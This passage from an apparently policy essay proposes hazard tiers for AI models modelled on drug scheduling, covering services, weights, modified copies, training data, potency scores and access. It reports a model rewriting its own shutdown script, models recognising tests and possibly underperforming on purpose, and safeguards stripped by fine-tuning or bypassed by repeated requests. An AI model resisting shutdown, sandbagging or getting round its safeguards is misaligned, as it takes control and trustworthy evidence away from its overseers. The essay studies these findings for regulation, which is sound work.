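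The two empty cells at the top right, for drugs that are both an especially serious risk and very useful, matter more for AI. The convention can leave them empty partly because strong opioids such as morphine and fentanyl, the obvious candidates, come under an older treaty, from 1961. Leading AI models belong in those cells because, for example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software could help someone repair it or break into it. A grid for AI models would have to fill those cells, and the hardest choice in the scheme would be between strict limits and supervised access.

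Countries have some freedom to depart from the grid. The U.S. Code allows the United States to send the UN a "notice of qualified acceptance" if it will not apply all the controls of a new listing. If domestic proceedings will not finish in time, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order placing the drug in Schedule IV or V, whichever suits the minimum treaty obligations. A country can therefore meet a deadline with light controls while it decides whether to adopt stricter ones.

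### Precursors and substitutes

A third treaty, the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, deals with drug precursors. For a chemical to qualify for control, the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of independent experts, must find that illicit manufacturers often use it and that they make drugs on a scale that causes serious public health or social problems. The Board must also consider how extensive, important and varied the chemical's lawful uses are, and how easily people could switch to a substitute, both for lawful purposes and for making illicit drugs.

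Controls disrupt lawful use very little when lawful users can easily switch to another chemical, but they also achieve little when traffickers can do the same. A chemical is therefore best suited to strict control if factories could replace it and traffickers could not, and least suited if the reverse is true. Before the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on a listing, the board must also predict how it would affect both lawful use and illicit manufacture.

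The European rules on explosives precursors apply the lawful half of this test by considering whether a weaker product would do the same job. The trafficking half is close to marginal risk for an AI model, and it can mislead someone who classifies one item at a time. If ten similar models are available, they can judge each one harmless because the other nine exist, even though the ten together may have made an attack much easier. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. As they controlled the traditional ingredients of amphetamine-type drugs, traffickers switched to close chemical relatives, and the commission has had to add those to its tables too.

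### Classes that state how to buy something

Australia's Poisons Standard sorts medicines, household and farm chemicals and illegal drugs into one set of ten schedules. Several schedules are defined by how the public may obtain a substance. Pharmacies sell Schedule 2 medicines from the shelf, a pharmacist must be involved in the sale of Schedule 3 medicines, and Schedule 4 medicines need a prescription. Schedule 8 holds controlled drugs such as morphine, and Schedule 9 holds prohibited substances such as heroin. Schedules 5 to 7 cover chemicals, labelled "Caution", "Poison" and "Dangerous Poison" respectively. The numbers are not a ranking, since supermarkets sell many Schedule 5 cleaning products from the shelf while all Schedule 4 medicines need a prescription.

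Officials consider a substance's risks and benefits, its toxicity, how widely and for what purposes people use it, its potential for abuse, and how manufacturers formulate and package it. Packaging can decide the class, as it does for paracetamol tablets in Australia. Since February 2025, supermarkets there have been able to sell packs of up to 16, while packs of up to 50 are in Schedule 2 and packs of up to 100 are in Schedule 3. The tablets are identical, but a larger pack makes a fatal overdose easier, so buyers face more checks.

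A class of this kind specifies what access is permitted, and a shop assistant can apply it without knowing any toxicology. It gives much less information about danger. Schedule 4 includes both amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and methotrexate, a far more toxic drug for cancer and arthritis. A regulator who gave AI models labels such as "open download" or "verified users only" would have to record the underlying scores separately. Otherwise, nobody could later tell whether a model was restricted to verified users because of what it could do or because of who might get hold of it.

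## Deciding whether to classify data, weights, a service or a modified copy

GHB (gamma-hydroxybutyric acid) is a sedative that some people take at parties and that attackers have used to drug their victims. In 2000 the United States put it in Schedule I, but reserved a place in Schedule III for any GHB medicine that the FDA might approve. In 2002 the FDA approved sodium oxybate, the sodium salt of GHB, for people with narcolepsy. The medicine is therefore in Schedule III, although it delivers the same active substance as the street drug in Schedule I.

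Part of the gap comes from the rule that an approved medicine can't stay in Schedule I. But approval alone could have left sodium oxybate in Schedule II, with fentanyl. The way patients get it helps to justify the lighter class. Doctors and patients enrol in a safety programme, and a certified pharmacy ships the medicine straight to the patient, which leaves few points where anyone could divert it. Trafficking it still carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, the same as for street GHB, rather than the usual ten for Schedule III.

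The same active substance can belong to two tiers if one product containing it has safeguards that make it hard to divert. Anyone classifying an AI model has to first decide what the tier applies to. There are at least four options: the training data, the weights, a service built on the weights, and modified copies made by other people.

### A service and a download of the same model

Some developers run a guarded service and also publish the weights behind it. The service is then like sodium oxybate and the download like street GHB, so each needs its own tier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that distributes its models both ways, now requires separate approvals for the two, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

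A separate tier for the service is useful even when anyone can download the same model. People can make street GHB from an industrial solvent, but nobody treats that as a reason to put the medicine in Schedule I. Doing so would hurt patients and barely reduce the street supply. Heavy restrictions on the service would likewise push determined users towards the download, where nobody keeps logs.

The comparison doesn't hold for theft, because a stolen bottle of sodium oxybate runs out, whereas one stolen copy of the weights can be duplicated for everybody. A model available only as a service therefore needs a second, provisional tier for its weights. That tier would determine how well the developer must protect them, and it would apply in full if they were stolen or leaked.

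### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro 0813 in August 2026 and paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to evaluate it. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the findings. The full report is 84 pages long and, by the count in Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia ran the model with and without extra guardrails added outside the weights.

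The result that drew most attention concerns shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes an environment containing a script that would switch the model off when it finished its task. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the script in 40 per cent of relevant cases. In one of them it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With guardrails, the rate was 12 per cent.

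Those percentages are shares of relevant cases, but the public summary doesn't give the total. If each rate came from 25 cases, the counts would be ten and three, and chance could explain much of the gap. Faisal also reports that 80 per cent of the unguarded runs contained signs that the model had recognised a test. Concordia AI itself advises caution in reading the shutdown results for this reason.

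Potency here measures misuse, and the attack tests are better evidence of that than shutdown resistance, which is weak evidence. When testers adapted their prompts to get round the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

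V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas tested, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. The attack results are still a good reason to classify the service and the download separately, since the same weights gave much weaker protection without the guardrails. A regulator who looked only at the capability finding might give both one low tier.

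Even the unguarded tests did not cover modified copies. The evaluators used a programming interface and had no access to the weights, so their results roughly describe the model as downloaded, before anyone modifies it. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, auditors should have full access to the weights before an open release so that they can fine-tune the model themselves.

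### Why a test of the original doesn't cover its copies

An evaluator tests one file. Once that file is public, other people can modify it or connect it to tools, and upload the result for others to change again. Toh and Jain point out that nobody has to evaluate these later versions before people use them, and that the gap between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them derived from a fairly small number of original releases.

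Removing the safeguards takes little money and little data. Toh and Jain cite one team that needed only about a hundred examples. An attacker can prompt the original model to write the examples instead of collecting them, as Tse and colleagues explain. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to draft medical notes may end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

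Lost safeguards are the easier half of the problem when assigning a hazard tier. Potency is measured with the safeguards off, so a copy that has only stopped refusing is no more potent than the original, and a proper test of the original already covers it. An evaluator who tested the original only with its refusals working will have underestimated its potency. Tse and colleagues report that the difference in dangerous capability between intact and stripped models widens with scale, so this error is greater for larger models.

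Copies that gain abilities are harder to classify. Someone might train a copy on specialist data that the original wasn't trained on, or give it tools that let it carry out a long task alone. Testing the original can't establish how potent the modified copy is, although tests that include hostile fine-tuning give some idea of the upper limit.

### What drug law does about chemical relatives

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because a chemist can change a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as a new drug. The US Analogue Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The substance must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

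The rule applies only to substances meant for human consumption, which is why sellers of synthetic stimulants labelled them "bath salts" and "not for human consumption". The Act doesn't define "substantially similar", so opposing experts can argue about it in each trial. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

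A different rule covers fentanyl-related substances. In 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole class in Schedule I, and in 2025 Congress made that permanent. The definition lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, and any unscheduled substance that results from one or more of them is in the class. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines some families of nerve agents in much the same way. A chemist can check a molecule against a definition like this before making it, which is an advantage over the Analogue Act.

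The drawback is that the class includes untested substances, some of which may be harmless or even useful as medicines. It also misses drugs with a similar effect but a different structure. For example, the fentanyl definition doesn't cover nitazenes, a separate family of synthetic opioids, some of which are stronger than fentanyl.

### A matching rule for modified models

A rule for AI could borrow the fentanyl approach for copies that contain the original's weights and keep an effects test for the rest. By default, a copy would take the tier of the model it came from. That spares regulators from testing millions of files, and it tells people who fine-tune models where they stand before they publish anything. The common changes might be handled like this:

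| Change | What it may do | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Makes existing potency easier to use | Keep the original's tier, which should already assume this |
| Compressing the model | Lets cheaper machines run it, perhaps with some loss of ability | Keep the original's tier unless tests support a lower one |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Usually adds little potency, but can weaken refusals | Keep the original's tier |
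| Fine-tuning on hazardous data, or adding powerful tools | Can raise potency | Test again |
| Merging two models | Can combine their abilities | Take the higher of the two tiers until tested |
| Training a new model on the original's answers | Can pass on abilities without passing on any weights | Test the new model's abilities directly |

The last row shows the nitazene problem. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can produce similar abilities without sharing weights, so a rule that covers only models built from the original's weights would miss the new model.

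Such a rule would also need a way to establish a model's ancestry. A forensic chemist can identify a molecule from a sample, but a model's file may not contain an accurate record of where it came from. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's parent from its weights, and watermarks meant to survive modification. A determined person can defeat both. They would probably work well enough for most people, who have no reason to hide what they did, but less well for the few who matter most.

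Someone must also be responsible for the new test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whoever modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is sensible for a company that adapts a model and sells it, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to run an evaluation. The original developer therefore has to allow for foreseeable modified copies before deciding whether to release the model.

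### Training data as an ingredient

Training data is the closest thing an AI model has to a precursor. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing covered by the levels below; this is the vast majority of biological data, and it stays unrestricted |
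| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species, survive or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | How variants of viruses with human pandemic potential become more dangerous than known natural strains |

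The ordering resembles the one for chemical precursors, and access rules would tighten at each level. At the top level, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only checked results. They could not export the raw weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data, so the data's class would also determine how the model could be handled.

There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Members of Bloomfield's team later fine-tuned it on viruses that infect people, which made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. If a model's weights are public, leaving data out therefore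 helps only while the data is hard for others to obtain.

Bloomfield and colleagues state that the levels assume laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous abilities. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, data now in Level 1 may matter far more than its level implies. The proposal concentrates on newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

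Data control suits specialist biology models better than general chatbots. According to Tse and colleagues, filtering hazardous material out of training data is among the most durable defences for open weights. But a user can still give a capable model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. A low level for the data therefore does not guarantee a low tier for the finished model, which evaluators would still have to test.

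### A rule for choosing the unit

The classification should cover whatever people will be able to hold or use once the decision takes effect, and the score should count only the safeguards they cannot remove. When deciding whether to open a hosted service, this means classifying the service with its filters and identity checks. When deciding whether to publish weights, it means classifying the weights together with the copies that others could foreseeably make from them. A modified copy needs its own classification when it gains abilities that the original classification did not account for. Data needs one when its release would let people build or restore a dangerous ability.

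A regulator who gives one tier to everything sold under a model's name will misclassify some of it. A tier strict enough for the download of V4 Pro would burden the guarded service for little gain, while one that suited the service would be too lax for the download. Classifying only the original file would leave a more dangerous modified copy in too lax a tier, but classifying every copy from scratch would overwhelm evaluators with harmless ones. The hardest error to correct is publishing weights based on tests done with the guardrails on, because the release is permanent.

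## Measuring what a model could help someone do

Toxicologists can sum up how poisonous a chemical is in one number, the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. In rats it is about 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for sodium cyanide and about 3,000 for table salt, so cyanide is roughly 500 times as poisonous. But the LD50 measures only acute poisoning. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure even though it is not acutely poisonous, so the GHS grades acute poisoning and cancer separately.

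A general AI model also needs a separate score for each kind of harm, and it has no equivalent of milligrams per kilogram. Four domains cover most of what evaluators test:

- Cyberattack: finding flaws in software and using them to break in.
- Chemical and biological harm: helping someone make or use a weapon.
- Manipulation: changing what people believe or do by deceiving or pressuring them.
- Loss of control: the model itself acting against its operators' wishes and avoiding being stopped.

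According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for much the same things. Loss of control differs from the rest because the model causes the harm by itself, without a malicious user. The potency score should still cover only whether the model could cause this harm, and how often it tries should be measured separately.

A classifier should record all four scores and not average them. A model that scored 4 for cyberattack and 0 in the other three domains would average 1, the same as a nearly harmless model that scored 1 in every domain.

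### Comparing models on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. It costs little to run and can be run on any model, so it works well for comparing a model with a reference model, as DeepSeek also does in its release scheme. Anthropic used such a comparison to conclude that Claude Sonnet 5 could not automate AI research. The company had already decided that a stronger model, Mythos 5, could not do so, and Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability.

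That argument holds only if the new model is weaker on every test, and results are often mixed. NIST, the US standards agency, published scores for seven models on tests that include two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. Two of the models were almost level on CVE-Bench, at 65.6 and 66.7 per cent, but scored 73.5 and 46.9 per cent respectively on Cybench.

A high score can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. But the biologists who worked with the model on weapons scenarios gave it a median of only 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Chemists disagreed more sharply. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

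Benchmarks are therefore good for ranking models and spotting a jump between one model and the next, but poor at showing whether a person could use a model's answers to build a working weapon.

### Trials with and without the model

Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Anthropic ran one in virology for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Participants had to write a protocol, the instructions for a piece of laboratory work. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports mean scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using an agentic version of Mythos Preview, which carries out many steps by itself. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an older model, Opus 4.6.

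That is a large uplift on paper, but a protocol with four critical failures would probably not work as written, and the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry it out in a lab.

Active Site, a research organisation, tested laboratory work in a trial that it ran in mid-2025 and published in 2026. It gave 153 novices basic virology tasks. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The result is still a reason not to treat a score for written work as a measure of what people can do in a laboratory.

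Trials are slow and expensive, so developers also run exercises in which everyone has the model. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it.

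Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.2 with two new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

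These exercises are safer than asking people to plan an attack, and they show what skilled users can get out of a model. They don't measure uplift properly, because participants can only guess how well they would have done without the model. After two days of relying on it, they may underestimate what they could have managed with a library and a search engine.

### Capability thresholds

The leading developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets four. The table gives the company's verdict on Mythos 5.1 for each.

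| Threshold | The model could... | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Treated as met, as a precaution |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Not met |
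| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | plausibly carry out sabotage in a place where people rely on it and give it access to sensitive assets | Applies |
| Automated research | replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Not met |

Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, was also judged to be below CB-2 and the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card, agrees about CB-2 but disputes the decision on automated research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The threshold is 2, so the estimate doesn't settle whether it was crossed. METR (2026) separately evaluated Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was a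 substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", including one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. Someone who classifies models by copying one company's list could therefore end up with no score for manipulation.

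The frameworks usefully measure models against a fixed baseline. Anthropic judges CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021. Potency scores would drift if evaluators compared each model with whatever came out the month before. The help that other current models already give counts towards marginal risk, not potency.

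The main weakness of thresholds is that they are descriptions, so no test result automatically counts as crossing one. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company can tell how high a result would have to be to cross a threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

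A yes-or-no threshold also hides close calls. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It tightened access to some of the model's biology abilities anyway, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from the Mythos 5 case that developers should add levels between CB-1 and CB-2. A graded score would serve the same purpose, since it would show a rise in capability even when a model stays below the threshold.

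### Testing with the safeguards off

Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red teaming (attempts by experts to get dangerous help), uplift trials and some automated tests. For these evaluations, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version trained without the safeguards. That version still refused occasionally, so its scores may slightly understate what it can do.

Testing without the service's filters is essential for an open-weight model, because a download comes without them. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on its maker's filtered service with the same model's published weights on another company's computers, and the results differed materially. The filter can't explain the whole difference, because the first set-up let the model reason at length before answering and the second did not. If testers turn off reasoning as well as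 the filter, they can still understate what a downloader would get.

To test an open-weight model properly, evaluators should remove the service's filters and the model's trained refusals, but leave on everything that makes it more capable. They should test a guarded model the same way.

### What Moonshot gained by removing hacking data

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger second phase of training, and promises the full weights by 4 November. As that training grew, the model got steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had tried to teach it this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two stages of training. Moonshot removed that material from both stages before the open release and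 kept the ordinary coding tasks.

The company then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing each up to three attempts per task. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

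The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it reversed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement over K3 that the new training had produced. An attacker can make up part of the loss by trying again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would imply success rates of about 54 and 43 per cent per attempt, and the released model's score would exceed 90.5 per cent by the fifth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and more attempts won't help with one that is beyond the model, so an attacker would probably need somewhat more than two extra attempts to make up the difference.

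The loss may not be permanent either, because someone with the weights could train the model on the large amount of public writing about software security. A fuller test would have measured how much training it takes to recover the 9.5 points.

Moonshot argues that the release is justified because K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It says it does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that defenders also need good models, for example to check old code that nobody reviews. The argument about defenders belongs under beneficial use. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because those models are protected by filters and account checks. For an attacker who can't get past these, the relevant comparison is with the best model already free to download. If that was K3, the release raised the score from 33 to 81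 per cent.

AISI had already warned after testing K3 that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Removing the data was still worthwhile, because it had little downside for Moonshot and made the hardest attacks somewhat less reliable, and few developers publish a comparison with and without such a measure. But the reduction is too small to justify a lower potency score, and a regulator should be wary of a developer who cites a cut of this size to argue for lighter duties.

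### How a score can be too low

Most testing errors understate ability. A model may fail a task only because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or too little time. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models had two hours to analyse genetic sequences and design new ones. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in a second version, where models had 24 hours and could read reports on eight earlier attempts. A determined attacker may have weeks, so evaluators should publish the time limit with the score and check whether results are still improving when time runs out.

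Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where signs inside the model link the recognition to an actual choice. By that measure, the rate was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

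Both figures come from tests of conduct, so they are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back on any biology or hacking task. But a model that knows it is being tested could hold back. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI has found models can underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that by December 2025 it had seen no sign of them doing so unprompted. That last finding is a year old, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

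One way to check whether a test underestimates a model is to train a copy briefly on similar tasks. If the copy scores much higher than so little training should allow, either the original was holding back or the test didn't bring out its full abilities. In both cases, the higher score is the better estimate of potency.

The third error appears only after the test, because a model can do more once someone connects it to better tools, such as a program that lets it run code and correct its own mistakes for hours. Moonshot obtained most of its published Kimi scores by running the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so those scores measure the model and the tool together. When a better tool appears, the developer of a guarded model can test again and restrict the service further. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights are published, so its score should allow for tools that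 people are likely to build while it is still in use.

### A potency scale from 0 to 4

The scale below adapts the rubric that Anthropic's experts used to rate uplift. Its top two points are close to CB-1 and CB-2. A classifier would apply the scale to each domain separately.

| Score | What the model could do with its safeguards off |
|---|---|
| 0 | It gives no more help towards serious harm than textbooks or a simple web search. |
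| 1 | It gathers and explains published knowledge about as well as a junior specialist. This saves time but hardly changes who could succeed. |
| 2 | It gives trained people specific, usable help and fills gaps outside their own field. People without training would still very probably fail. |
| 3 | It gives people with basic technical training a realistic chance of causing severe harm that would normally take a specialist. |
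| 4 | It can replace world-leading specialists or do the whole job itself, which makes possible harm that even well-funded teams could rarely cause before. |

For loss of control, the scale has to describe what the model could do on its own. A model would score 3 if it could carry out serious sabotage and hide it from ordinary monitoring, and 4 if it could probably do so even under the best monitoring available.

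When the evidence falls between two scores, giving the higher one is safer for any model whose weights may become public. On chemical and biological harm, the experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 would suggest a 2, but its benchmark results and Anthropic's decision to treat it as CB-1 support a 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro should also get a 3 for cyberattack, though this score is somewhat uncertain because the test supplied a hint and the software's source code and covered only one part of an attack. The version that scored 90.5 per cent would also get a 3.

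## Measuring how easily the capability can be obtained

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but using it in an attack still takes large computers and some skill, or help from someone who has both. The barriers around a guarded model are mostly accounts, filters and identity checks. An accessibility score has to cover both kinds of barrier, because either can keep someone from using the full capability.

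### Six parts of access

Labels such as "open" and "closed" hide most of these differences. Access is easier to score in parts that a scorer can check separately.

| Part | What a scorer can check |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Whether the weights are public and, if not, which people, organisations and countries the developer accepts |
| Cost | The price of finishing a typical dangerous task, on rented as well as purchased computers |
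| Skill | Whether a user must set up servers or only type into a chat window, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Identity | What proof of identity and purpose the developer demands, and who checks it |
| Logging | What the developer records, how long it keeps the records and whether anyone reviews them |
| Withdrawal | Whether the developer can close an account or take the model back |

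Eligibility, cost and skill largely determine how many people can reach the capability. Identity checks also keep some people out, but like logs and the power to close accounts, they matter most after someone has gained access, because they make misuse easier to trace and stop. A licence that forbids weapons work should carry almost no weight, because breaching a contract won't worry someone who is planning a crime.

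### Why a download may be hard to use

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that the debate over open models pays too much attention to what developers make available and too little to whether people can use it. They divide access into three axes:

- Resourcing is the hardware, hosting and money that a model needs.
- Technical usability covers interfaces, fine-tuning and the skill needed to run the model.
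- Utility is whether the model's abilities are of use to a particular group, which depends on such things as the languages it handles and whether it accepts images.

They compared two open-weight and two closed models that ranked near the top of a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. The prices below are from that time. A token is a chunk of text a little shorter than a word.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
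|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Withheld | Withheld |
| Processors needed for a private copy | 8 to 12, at about $25,000 each | 8, at about $32,000 each | Not possible | Not possible |
| Cost of those processors | $200,000 to $300,000 | $256,000 | – | – |
| Hosted price per million tokens read | $5 | $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| Hosted price per million tokens written | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |

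The open models were harder to use than the closed ones if only hardware is considered. A student with a bank card could send questions to GPT-4, but would have needed at least $200,000 of processors, plus servers, to run a private copy of Llama. Scoring every downloadable model as fully accessible would have ignored this hardware requirement.

Other companies hosted both open models, though, so an attacker could use them without buying hardware. DeepSeek V3 cost less than a tenth as much as Claude per output token. An attacker who wants a private copy can also rent eight processors for $24 an hour, assuming an illustrative price of $3 an hour each. The purchase price of hardware is therefore a poor guide to who can use a model, and a scorer should look for the cheapest route.

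Costs also fall over time. People could already run the smallest models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 on a personal computer, though with some loss of quality. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, models that fit on consumer graphics processors in August 2025 matched the leading models from a year or less before. A cost score should therefore be dated.

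Users could fine-tune all four models, including the closed ones, through a service. Solaiman and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can override safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights. If a guarded service offers fine-tuning, a scorer has to test that as well as the chat window.

Solaiman and colleagues don't turn their axes into a score, and their utility axis is hard to fit into a hazard tier because it mixes capability with access. The ability to read longer documents makes a model more capable for every user, so it belongs under potency. Language support affects access, because a model that works well in Urdu can be used by people who could do little with an English-only one, and some of them will be attackers.

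### The cost and skill of an attack

The price of a finished task is more informative than the price of a token, because a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a long run against a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also reports that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time.

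For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore buy about 71 runs of V4 Pro. The extra runs help if V4 Pro fails by chance, but much less if it always stops at the same step. V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

Stronger open models cost more to use, but a criminal gang can still afford them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That price deters vandals but few people who expect to make money.

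The skill needed depends partly on the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. A person who fails can try again, and if each attempt were independent, even the 64 per cent rate would give a 95 per cent chance of success within three tries. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models.

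Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The finding about GLM is better supported because others found much the same in earlier open models. NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. When V4 Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to agree by repeating the request.

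### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

Both companies let approved users do security work that their public services would block. Starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access instead of one. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any level. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for the Defense Access level.

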